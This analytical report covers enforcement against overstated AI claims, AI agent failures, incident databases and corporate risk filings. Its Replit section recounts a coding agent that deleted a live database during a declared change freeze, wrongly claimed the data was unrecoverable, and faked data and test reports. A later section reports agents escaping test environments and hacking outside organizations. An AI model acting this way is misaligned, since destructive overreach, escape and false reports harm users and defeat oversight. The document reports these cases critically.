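"Zero bias" was a reckless claim even for a good product. Testing a finite number of faces can show that the difference between two groups is probably smaller than some amount, but not that it is exactly zero. "Bias" also has several meanings, as the COMPAS dispute showed, and an advertiser is responsible for any reasonable meaning that customers take from its claim.

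The FTC's order against IntelliVision became final in January 2025 and lasts 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025). It bars the company from making claims about accuracy, bias or spoofing without competent and reliable testing, with a penalty of up to $51,744 per violation. IntelliVision accepted the order on the FTC's usual terms, which require no admission of wrongdoing. The FTC's announcement identifies no one whom the software wrongly locked out or let in. The FTC did not need to identify anyone, because its case was that IntelliVision lacked evidence for its claims.

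### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

States have their own laws against deceptive advertising. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries and notes about hospital patients. Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) calls it the first such settlement by a state attorney general over generative AI.

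According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces had advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below one per 100,000, where hallucinations are false or misleading output. The two limits are the same number. They cover only critical or severe hallucinations, so less serious ones could be far more common without affecting either figure.

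A rate that low is hard to establish. If the unit is a summary, a tester would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe error to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000:

(1 − 1/100,000)^300,000 ≈ 0.05

Reading 300,000 summaries at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Pieces had produced over 5.4 million summaries, so it had enough to review. It could have used software to pick out suspicious summaries for people to check, but then the result would depend on how many errors the software missed.

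Paxton's office found the advertised figures "likely inaccurate" and said they may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product and sending it patient data in real time. But the state did not announce an error rate of its own, so the public learned that the advertised figures were doubtful but not what the true ones were.

Pieces defended itself more fully than the other two vendors. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, the company vigorously denied wrongdoing and said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also objected that the agreement does not mention safety, though the state's press release did, and that the industry has no common scale for rating the severity of hallucinations.

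The complaint about the press release seems fair, since an unsupported error rate doesn't prove that anyone was in danger. The lack of a common scale for severe hallucinations is a weaker defense for Pieces, because it gives a company that advertises a rate more reason to explain what it counted.

If Pieces advertises a metric, the agreement requires it to define the metric and disclose how it calculated it. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the company can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the metric. Pieces must also tell customers about known limitations and risks to patients. It paid no penalty, and the agreement lasts five years.

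Pieces announced $25 million in new funding a week before the settlement became public, and two health systems were prominent among the investors. Some of the organizations best placed to check the figure therefore had a financial interest in it being right.

### Harmful products with honest labels

The two federal cases and the Texas case all began with a vendor's written claim. If Workado had advertised that its detector caught about half of AI-written marketing text, the FTC would have had no case about accuracy, but human writers would have faced the same risk of false accusation. A false-advertising case also would not have suited the people Michigan's software falsely accused, because they had bought nothing.

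An advertising case can reveal information that only the vendor has. Outsiders could test IntelliVision's software, but could not easily have learned how many people were in its training data.

The FTC can sometimes act even when no one has made a false claim, because its statute also prohibits unfair practices. In December 2023 it banned the drugstore chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The agency alleged that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to customers in hundreds of stores. The case concerned how a deployer used a system and what happened to the people it was used on, which is much closer to what someone harmed by software would want a regulator to examine.

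Since 2025, however, the FTC has become more reluctant to restrict AI products that their sellers describe honestly. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to review its earlier AI investigations and orders and seek changes to any that unduly burdened innovation. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, which had barred the company from offering any service that generates customer reviews.

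The reasons, as DiResta summarizes them, were that the FTC had not alleged that Rytr itself wrote deceptive marketing, that its tool was inherently deceptive, or that it knew or should have known that customers would use the tool to break the law. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, had dissented from the original case, arguing that the mere possibility of fraud does not make a writing tool illegal.

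This argument is legally strong. Plenty of ordinary software, including word processors, can be used to write fake reviews, and nobody wants the FTC to ban it. The argument is weaker on what Rytr could have foreseen, since it was easy to predict that some sellers would use an unlimited supply of generated reviews to deceive customers. Suppliers can still be liable after the reversal if they provide the false claims themselves. Fleischaker reports that the FTC has recently charged vendors that gave misleading sales material to the companies reselling their products.

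### The cases since 2025

DiResta calls the result a "dual approach", with less enforcement against AI tools and continued enforcement against false claims about them. The Workado order and the case against Air AI, which sold phone-calling agents to small businesses, date from this period.

Cox Media Group sold advertisers a service called "Active Listening", which supposedly used AI to target local ads at people based on conversations that their phones and other devices had picked up with their consent. The FTC alleged that the service did not listen to anyone, and that Cox and two smaller firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring the three companies to pay $930,000 in total.

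In this case, an accurate description would have been less alarming than the advertisement. The advertisers paid for surveillance they didn't get, and the public had reason to worry about a system that didn't exist. Exposing the overclaim was good news for the people supposedly under surveillance, which is rare.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which addresses companies that secretly steer what their AI tells people. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm blog, explains the reasoning. AI companies present their products as aiming for accurate and useful answers, so customers expect that. A company may therefore be deceiving customers if it designs its system to pursue some other goal, such as an ideological one, without telling them.

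The FTC would apply this even to companies that change their systems' outputs to comply with state law. It named Colorado's AI Act, which can make AI companies liable for discrimination caused by their customers' use of a system. A clear and prominent disclosure could avoid the problem, but one in the fine print would not.

The proposal mostly excludes ordinary mistakes. According to DiResta, inaccurate output is not necessarily a violation, but a company may deceive people by misrepresenting how likely errors are. A vendor that advertised a hallucination rate, as Pieces did, would therefore still need evidence for it, while a vendor that did not mention its error rate would face less legal risk.

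The theory makes sense for a chatbot that secretly slants its answers. It works less well for corrections to biased software, because the uncorrected output may be the inaccurate one. If a hiring model has learned from managers who underrated older applicants, raising those applicants' scores could make the scores more accurate.

The proposal passed 2-0, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), and drew objections from several sides. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argued in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) wanted the whole statement withdrawn, calling it an attempt to expand the FTC's powers beyond what Congress had granted. The think tank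 TechFreedom (2026) endorsed one part, the principle that AI products are not exempt from deception law.

Even if the FTC adopted the statement, it would not directly bind anyone. BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026) describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. Comments closed on July 31, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version as of early December 2026.

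### Investors and competitors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, has also brought cases since 2024 against investment advisers that misrepresented their use of AI, and shareholders have filed class actions on similar grounds. These cases concern whether a company misled its investors. If a company had told investors the truth about its face-recognition system, they would have no claim even if the system failed thousands of people.

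Competitors have a better reason to test the product itself. The federal Lanham Act lets a company sue a rival whose false advertising harms its business. The advertising industry also runs the National Advertising Division, which reviews claims and publishes nonbinding recommendations. Fleischaker says its reviewers have repeatedly found AI features advertised before release, demonstrations that the product could not consistently match, and productivity claims based on users' impressions rather than measurements. A rival knows where to look for such weaknesses, though it may not want to publicize one that its own product shares.

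### Do vendors test more or say less?

A vendor that can't support an advertised number can comply with the law by running a proper test, which costs money and may produce a bad result, or by deleting the number, which costs almost nothing. Workado promised customers in a letter that it would make no more accuracy claims unless it could prove them, a promise it could keep without ever running a test.

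The order also makes it expensive to keep advertising an accurate score. CyberScoop interprets it to mean that Workado must repeat its testing whenever it makes a claim, because detectors get worse as new language models appear. This is sensible, since last year's score is a poor guide to how well a detector works on this year's chatbots, but it gives a small company another reason not to advertise a score.

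Fleischaker, a lawyer, advises companies to keep records of the testing behind their claims, which encourages testing. She also advises them to separate present capabilities from future plans, noting that statements about plans may carry a different risk. This makes the advertising more honest, but a vendor could also change "our AI does this" to "we are working on this" without changing the product.

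The threat of punishment is modest. Workado, IntelliVision and Pieces paid no fines, and the federal penalty applies only if a company violates its order. A vendor can therefore exaggerate once and face only legal fees and some embarrassment.

Given their incentives, most vendors will probably respond to false-advertising cases by saying less about their products, and testing will probably increase mainly where customers insist on it. This is partly a guess, because nobody seems to have measured what vendors did before and after these cases. Buyers could push vendors to test by refusing to buy without test results. Some hospitals may do so, but many of the GovAI Coalition's fact sheets still had none a year into Operation AI Comply.

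Leaving out an error rate has some value, because a hospital may then ask for one, which it probably wouldn't do if the vendor claimed one error in 100,000. But a rival of Workado's that called its detector "highly reliable" without giving a number would have been a less obvious target for the FTC.

Texas went further than the FTC on this point by requiring Pieces to tell its customers about known limitations and risks whether or not it advertises any figures. The requirement applies only to Pieces, though, and the company says the state can lift it on request after one year.

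## Failures of AI agents at Air AI, Replit and the leading developers

Workday's match ratings, Evolv's alarms and Pieces' hospital summaries go to a person who is supposed to decide what happens next. An AI agent carries out the task itself, for example by calling a customer or changing a record, so when it fails, the mistaken action has already had effects.

Companies that sell scores promise that the scores are accurate, while companies that sell agents tend to promise that the agents can replace workers. The buyer saves the most money if nobody has to watch the agent, so exaggerating what it can do encourages the buyer to remove the person who would have caught its mistakes. The exaggeration also makes it harder for the vendor to use a defense available to sellers of scores. Thomson Reuters could say that it only sold flags and that California decided to stop the payments, but that argument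 is awkward for a company that advertised software needing no supervision.

### Agent washing and the doubts of 2025

"Agent washing" is a form of AI washing in which a vendor calls a chatbot or a scripted workflow an agent, although the software can't carry out tasks on its own. The practice is easy because "agent" has no agreed definition. Lazzaro (2025), in *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn’t match the hype*, reported that some companies used the word for fully autonomous systems and others for software that follows predefined steps, and that many products once called "assistants" were now called "agents". A buyer comparing two products sold as agents can't assume that their test results measure the same thing.

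Lazzaro also described a March 2025 survey in which the research firm CB Insights asked more than 40 customers about the agents they had bought. Nearly half mentioned problems with reliability. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave a reason to expect this when he pointed out that small errors compound over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never fixes a mistake, its chance of getting through 100 steps without an error is:

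0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

For 5,000 steps, the number Hassabis used, the chance is practically zero.

These doubts about what agents can do are now mostly out of date. Agents fix many of their own mistakes, for example by running a program, reading the error message and trying again. As of late 2026, the best ones often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, so a vendor who claims that much may well be telling the truth.

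It is harder to know how reliable an agent will be in a particular deployment. Suppose, to invent a number, that an agent does something destructive in one task out of 1,000, and a company gives it 1,000 tasks a year. The chance of at least one destructive action that year is:

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63

A test of 300 tasks would miss the problem about three times out of four. The damage also depends on factors that a vendor's benchmark score doesn't measure, such as whether the agent can reach the buyer's live data and whether the buyer's backups work.

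### Air AI's replacement for sales staff

Air AI, a Phoenix company, sold small businesses software that was supposed to hold phone conversations with their customers. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), the company advertised that the software "can do the entire job of a full time agent", talk for 10 to 40 minutes with "perfect recall" and take actions in more than 5,000 applications. One marketing slide compared the software with the average sales representative, who takes vacations, burns out and requires managers.

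The FTC sued Air AI in August 2025. DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025) suggested that this might be the first consumer protection case about the marketing of AI agents or about claims that they can replace employees.

According to the complaint, some buyers never got access to the software, and others found that it often could not call businesses, schedule appointments, record email addresses or answer questions accurately. Those buyers had to write an answer in advance for every question a caller might ask.

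One buyer spent months preparing a demonstration for a building company. The software read out parts of the script not meant to be spoken, hung up on people and made up answers to questions the script didn't cover. He decided he could not show it to the client.

No court tested these allegations, and the complaint doesn't include a failure rate. The FTC didn't need one, because it mostly charged Air AI with making false promises about earnings and refunds. The charges cover the software's performance only in one part of the telemarketing count.

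Air AI charged $15,000 to $30,000 for a package of coaching and software, and up to $100,000 for a license to resell its calling software to other businesses. Its marketing videos said that a single large client could bring a license holder a million dollars a month. The company told hesitant buyers about its refund guarantee, which promised all their money back if, for example, they didn't double it within six months. It also arranged loans, at interest rates of up to 24.99%, for people who couldn't afford the price.

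In August 2024, one of Air AI's owners emailed several buyers awaiting refunds that the company was completely out of cash. According to the FTC, the company kept selling licenses. One buyer worried that his refund would have to come from the next person to sign up.

Buyers paid Air AI roughly $19 million. The complaint put the largest individual losses at $100,000, while the FTC's press release from the same day put them at $250,000.

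In March 2026 the FTC asked the court to approve a settlement (*Unopposed Motion to Enter into Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction*, 2026). It includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC agreed to suspend most of it because the defendants could not pay. They would pay $50,000, about a quarter of one percent of what buyers had spent. The order would ban them from selling business opportunities and from making false claims about any product. According to the FTC's summary, they could still sell AI agents that they described honestly.

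### The deleted database at Replit

Replit sells a tool that builds software from plain-language instructions, a practice known as "vibe coding". According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), the company called itself "the safest place for vibe coding" and promoted the story of an operations manager with no coding skills who had used the tool to save his company $145,000.

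Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, tried Replit in July 2025 and posted about it almost every day. At first he called it the most addictive app he had used since childhood and said he wasn't mad about running up more than $600 in extra charges in three and a half days.

On July 18 Lemkin posted that Replit's agent had deleted his live database. It held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies, according to SaaStr. He had declared a freeze on all changes and, by his account, had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

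The agent then made things worse by claiming that it had destroyed every version of the database and that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway, and on July 19 he reported that it had worked. According to SaaStr, the agent was wrong because it had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. A customer who believed the message might have given up on data that was still there. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged it.

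The agent also generated an apology for "a catastrophic failure on my part" and an explanation that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. These statements made a good news story, but they are poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation when asked, whether or not it matches what caused the action.

The product's design explains more. Replit's apps used one database for both testing and live data, so an experimenting agent had direct access to real records. SaaStr admitted it had never considered that the two might share a database. A safety slogan could encourage the assumption that they were separate, but so could ordinary experience, since professional developers normally keep test and live data apart.

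Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly on July 20 that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He said the company had started separating test and live databases automatically and was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything. According to NDTV, he also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem.

Separating the databases was a good fix because even if the agent made the same mistake again, only test data would be at risk by default. But SaaStr wrote that users still had no way to enforce a freeze, and Lemkin reported that the agent broke a new one within seconds of his complaint.

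Some of the failures Lemkin described were much easier to miss than the deletion. Before he reported it, he complained that the tool was covering up bugs with fake data and giving false reports about its tests. He later described a 4,000-record database full of fictional people. A manager with no coding skills, the kind of customer Replit was courting, might have taken the fake data and false reports as signs that the software worked.

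The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor both have entries for the deletion. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) includes AI-generated text that describes "permanent data loss". The agent had told Lemkin the same thing, but it was wrong, and he got the data back. Anyone who relies on this record will think the harm was worse than it was.

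### Thirty months and two days

| | Air AI | Replit |
|---|---|---|
| What the vendor claimed | The software does a sales representative's whole job | "The safest place for vibe coding" |
| What went wrong | The agent was missing or failed at basic tasks | The agent deleted live data and misreported whether it was recoverable |
| Who made it public | Buyers, in reviews and at least four lawsuits, and then the FTC | One customer, on social media |
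| How long it took | About 30 months from the earliest sales in the complaint to the FTC's suit | Two days from his post to the chief executive's reply |
| Main public record | A federal court file | News reports and two incident databases |
| Who bore the cost | Buyers, who would get back $50,000 between them | The customer, who lost time and was promised a refund |

Consumers noticed Air AI's failures before the FTC did. By the time the agency sued, Trustpilot had 78 one-star reviews of the company and three positive ones, and at least four people had sued Air AI in 2024. The company failed to defend at least three of those lawsuits and kept selling. Reviews warn only people who look for them, and a court judgment has little effect on a company with no money.

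The type of failure also affected whether it got noticed. Lemkin could see that his database was empty, but an Air AI buyer whose phone agent gave bad answers could reasonably wonder whether his own script was at fault. The company offered him group coaching calls, which seldom solved the problem, and the refund guarantee gave him a reason to wait. License holders also had a reason to keep quiet because they were trying to resell the product, and a public complaint would have put off their own customers.

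Lemkin, by contrast, was already writing a public diary of the experiment, had an audience of software people and lost nothing by complaining. Replit had a reputation to protect and the money to respond. An unknown customer whose database was also emptied might have sent a support ticket and blamed himself for trusting the tool. Replit's apps had all shared the design that made the deletion possible, so other customers may well have lost data the same way, but the public record includes only Lemkin, who posted about it.

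AI agents may make failures easier to detect, because an action leaves traces that a score does not. These traces help mostly when the action damages something the customer looks at. They do little to expose invented records, or to help someone who gets a wrong answer from a company's phone agent and never learns that software made it up.

Neither episode produced an error rate, so a company choosing a calling or coding agent can use the failures only as a list of things to test.

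### When agents got out of test environments

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had got out of test environments that summer and hacked outside organizations. The agents hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face in OpenAI's case and three organizations in Anthropic's.

Unlike in the earlier cases, much of what the public knows about these incidents came from the developers. Workday withheld its bias tests under attorney-client privilege, and Evolv kept its knife-test results in a private report. OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit for publishing bad news about their own products.

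The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in October 2026 after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews. The questions covered security, external evaluation, how the companies monitor the use of their models, and whether the breaches had affected any organizations in the EU.

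Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the Commission responded more cautiously, saying it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

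It isn't clear that the AI Act applies, because the law exempts research and the agents got out during testing. The exemption is reasonable, since developers have to be able to test dangerous behavior before they release a product, and heavy rules on testing could leave them knowing less. But it makes most sense for experiments that stay in the laboratory, and these did not. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that far, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

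The US FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) linked the investigation to scrutiny of "previously undisclosed" security incidents. On October 14 the agency sent each company a demand, more than 50 pages long, for documents about incidents and safeguards, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). It also asked for marketing materials and planned to make executives testify.

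The request for marketing materials makes sense because the FTC mostly brings deception cases, and the organizations that the agents hacked were not harmed as customers. If a developer's safeguards fell short of what it advertised, the agency could bring a deception case much like the one against Evolv. The FTC has not announced any such theory, and it could also argue that careless testing is an unfair practice.

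Both investigations could discourage other companies from disclosing incidents if regulators mainly pursue the ones that companies disclose. The authorities can reduce that risk by treating companies that conceal incidents more harshly than those that disclose them, and by also questioning companies that have disclosed nothing.

### Do warnings of danger sell the product?

An admission that an agent broke into other companies' systems is embarrassing, but it also suggests that the agent is very capable. Critics argue more broadly that when a leading developer warns that its model is dangerous, it is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful, while sounding responsible. Vinsel's "criti-hype" also makes a model seem powerful, but it comes from the company's critics.

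Claude Mythos Preview is the obvious test case. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to the model because of its hacking ability and offered it to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. This made the model sound about as impressive as an ordinary advertisement could have.

Still, a warning can be true even if it is good for business. A drug company that warns about overdoses is also advertising that the drug is strong, but patients would want to know about the risk regardless. The motive behind a warning doesn't show whether it is accurate, so somebody has to check the capability.

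In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos's ability to find software flaws and to exploit them, which means turning them into working attacks. It found a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

Anthropic's warning held up well on one skill but less well on finding bugs, where accepting all of it would have meant expecting too much from the model. Dismissing the warning as marketing would still have meant being wrong about something important. Epoch could review only what was public, so its answer depends partly on what Anthropic chose to publish.

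Warnings can also harm a company more than advertising normally does. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI on November 12, 2026 to block their development of AI models. The nonprofits allege that the companies knowingly created a catastrophic risk, and they point to years of warnings by the companies' own executives. Mobley similarly used Workday's sales page against it. The nonprofits' lawsuit doesn't prove that the executives meant their warnings, since they may not have expected anyone to sue, but it makes warning of danger a riskier way to sell a product than calling it "the most scientifically advanced".

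The charge is stronger against warnings that nobody can check. A claim about what a model can do today is open to testing, as Epoch's review showed, whereas a forecast about what a future model might do can bring a company attention for years before anyone can show that it was wrong. (Whether talk of extreme risk also draws attention away from present harms is a separate question.)

### What developers publish about their agents

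Outside checks like Epoch's depend on developers publishing results. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, documents 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with the developers. For 25 of the 30, the developers had published no results from their own safety tests. For 23, the researchers found no information about third-party testing.

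As with New York's missing audits, someone may have run a test even if the result is missing. The index relies on what developers publish or tell the researchers, so it also can't count incidents they have never disclosed.

Published safety tests would help buyers, but they would not have told Lemkin the two things he needed to know, that the agent could reach SaaStr's live database and that the restore function worked. Developers normally test agents in their own environments, with permissions they have chosen. Buyers can check both things in an afternoon, using a copy of their data. SaaStr gave similar advice after the deletion. It recommended keeping agents away from live systems unless a person has given explicit, temporary permission, and testing backups without relying on what the agent says about them. This is sensible advice, but it requires some of the supervision that buyers were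 hoping to avoid.

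## What incident databases and company filings record

The number of entries in public AI incident collections doesn't track the amount of harm. Replit's agent deleted one customer's data, which he recovered, and the episode has an entry in each of two collections. Michigan's tens of thousands of false fraud findings share one entry. People often complain that AI hype leaves the failures of deployed systems less documented. Testing this with the public record first requires knowing how cases get into it.

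### How three databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database takes submissions, mostly news stories, through a public web form, and editors review them. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to look for a specific event with an identifiable AI system and some harm or near miss. The harm must be one that probably wouldn't have happened in the same way without the AI. By default, editors leave out general criticism of a product, errors that stay inside testing, ordinary inconvenience, and totals that nobody can trace to identifiable events.

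These rules are reasonable for an archive of events, but they exclude many functionality failures. Workado's detector caught only 53% of AI-written marketing text, but that becomes an incident only when somebody can identify a writer the tool harmed. The roughly 33,000 mostly false alerts in Dorchester County's schools might well count as ordinary inconvenience. Editors can make exceptions, as they did for ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, which consists mostly of error rates.

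An entry can also cover one harm or thousands. Editors add later reports about the same event to the existing entry. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the database's 12 entries for 2025 on chatbots and self-harm covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also relies on people to submit and review cases. It defines an incident as a "sudden" event that becomes public. As Li, Bickersteth and colleagues warned in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), this definition leaves out most harms that build up slowly, and the AI Incident Database has the same gap.

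The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is automated. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, explains the process in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*:

1. A news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.
2. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, which caused harm, hazards, which could plausibly cause it, and unrelated news.
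3. The models sort the individual articles too, and the most common label among them decides the event's label.
4. A model writes a summary and checks whether the event matches one already in the monitor.

The software groups articles about an event for four days, and later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. This works better for a car crash than for a fraud-detection system whose error rate becomes public three years later.

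Including hazards makes the total hard to interpret. The hazards listed for December 1, 2026 included a former OpenAI researcher's forecast that AI could wipe out up to $500 trillion in asset values, a Fitch stress test of company credit ratings that had led to no downgrades, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data center in orbit. Anyone who uses the combined total as a measure of failure is counting predictions and product announcements. Hype can therefore raise the total even when no system has done anything.

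Researchers who want to study only actual harm have to filter the entries. Allmendinger and colleagues screened the monitor's entries for actual harm and merged duplicates across the three collections, which left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. The monitor alone now lists about 19,500 entries.

### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

The OECD monitor's monthly count of incidents and hazards has been rising, as Mengesha and colleagues show, but people also use AI far more than they did a few years ago. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the count tripled while reporting habits stayed the same and AI use grew fivefold. Then incidents per use fell by 40%:

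3 ÷ 5 = 0.6

If AI use only doubled, incidents per use rose by 50%:

3 ÷ 2 = 1.5

Nobody has a good figure for how much use has grown across all kinds of AI systems, so the count can't show whether AI is getting safer or more dangerous. The OECD has also changed the monitor's method. It has used language models to sort entries since November 2024 and has been relabeling older entries to match, which may explain some of the growth in the count.

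Incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The OECD says it sorts about 1,000 AI-related events a day to find around ten incidents or hazards, although the same page also gives an average of 30, so the share is between about 1% and 3%. A falling share means that other AI news, such as product launches and stock prices, grew faster than news of incidents, so the share could halve even if AI systems harmed as many people as before.

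Of the monitor's data, this trend comes closest to supporting the complaint about hype, because failures seem to make up a shrinking share of the conversation about AI. But the number of incidents and hazards reported in the news has been rising, so it is hard to argue from this data that failures have become less documented overall.

The AI Incident Database's counts also depend on how much effort its editors put into searching. They added 109 entries between February and April 2026, partly by searching Balkan and other south-eastern European news for incidents they had missed (AI Incident Database, 2026). Many of those events were older. Atherton and McGregor warn that harms that occur inside private organizations or through ordinary administration may be underrepresented. Most of the harm in Michigan consisted of letters from a government agency, and rejecting a job application is also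 ordinary administration.

### Which themes gained and lost coverage

*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts entries from the OECD's incident monitor into 14 themes. The share of coverage rose for some themes, fluctuated for others, and declined for the rest. The paper tracks how attention shifted across synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health.

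According to TIME, self-driving cars, face recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often in incident reports before 2023. Since then, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered all three combined. TIME also says that reports of malicious use of AI, especially for scams and disinformation, have risen eightfold since 2022. Reports of harm from interactions with chatbots have also risen, while reports of discrimination fell in 2025.

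Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, grouped the AI Incident Database's reports by topic and found that the main topics changed over time. Robots and self-driving cars dominated from 2015 to 2018. By 2019 attention had moved to software with wider social effects, such as predictive policing, and by early 2022 there were many reports of biased algorithms in education, law and health care. After ChatGPT's release, generative AI became the dominant topic. Self-driving cars stayed prominent throughout.

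The fall in discrimination reports does not show that hiring software or risk scores have become fairer. Courts still use COMPAS, and California still runs benefit claims through its Thomson Reuters screen. A reporter who has already written about a biased score has less reason to write about it again, even if it still misjudges people, and editors are less likely to accept a second story.

### What companies tell investors

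Company filings differ from incident databases because the companies write them and can face lawsuits if they mislead. A company listed in the United States must tell the SEC about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 18,229 of these filings, from 328 companies, with the incidents in the three databases.

The researchers sorted incidents and warnings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. An incident counted as disclosed if the company warned of that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing afterward. The comparison needed filings from before and after each incident, which left 1,901 incidents.

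| | Company had warned of this type of risk before | Company had not |
|---|---|---|
| Next filing warned of it, or the company reported the incident | 845 | 99 |
| Neither | 7 | 950 |

Half of the incidents were therefore of a type the company never disclosed. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, covered the first type of harm but not the second.

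Companies had disclosed the type of risk for 67% of system failures, in which software broke down, made errors or came under attack, but for only 2% of social harms, such as disinformation, surveillance and concentration of power. Discrimination and privacy harms fell in between, with more than half undisclosed.

The researchers checked whether this could have happened just because some companies disclose more risks than others. They shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within each year, 1,000 times. Companies had actually warned in advance of 62% of system failures and 1% of social harms, compared with the 54% and 29% expected by chance.

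The researchers' explanation is that companies disclose what could cost them money. A malfunctioning product can lead to a recall or a lawsuit, while nobody in particular can sue over damage to a country's news media. Even among the 383 disclosed incidents involving the safety and limitations of AI systems, 245 came from warnings that named only the company as the party at risk.

In 58% of incidents where a company only supplied the AI system, it had already warned of that type of risk. The figure was 24% where the company only used someone else's system. This fits the Michigan and California cases, where the government agencies that used the software were also slow to look for its errors, though those agencies were outside the study.

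### Warnings are not admissions

The filings appear to be improving quickly. The share of incidents that were of a type the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

However, warning that AI might go wrong is different from reporting that it did. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%). They later revised their warnings to reflect the particular incident in only 23 cases. When a company had already warned of a risk that then materialised, it usually left the passage unchanged or changed it in ways unrelated to the incident.

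British annual reports show the same pattern more strongly. In 2025, 57.8% of reports by companies on the London Stock Exchange's Main Market mentioned AI as a risk, according to *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026). But only four of 9,821 reports from 2020 to 2026 described an incident that AI had caused.

A company's lawyers have good reason to add a sentence about AI errors to the annual report, since it is easy to add and helps if an investor sues. Cybersecurity warnings followed a similar pattern. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies began to warn about hacking whether or not they were especially exposed, and the warnings became less useful for predicting breaches. A company can also warn investors that its AI may make mistakes while advertising the AI's accuracy to customers on its website.

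### What the filings study can't show

Allmendinger and colleagues used a lenient test for disclosure. In 89 of 94 sampled matches, two checkers confirmed that the company's warning described the harm that occurred, but almost half of those 89 relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. A stricter test would have found fewer disclosures, so the 50% disclosure figure is in that sense an upper limit.

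The study also leaves out most incidents, because 6,771 of the 9,001 involved no company that files with the SEC. OpenAI, which was private, had more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Several vendors in this history, including HireVue, Workado, Air AI and Replit, would be missing for the same reason. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the matched incidents, so the results are mainly about very large firms. It may be legal for these firms to leave a single failure out of their filings, because one bad chatbot answer won't matter to an Alphabet shareholder.

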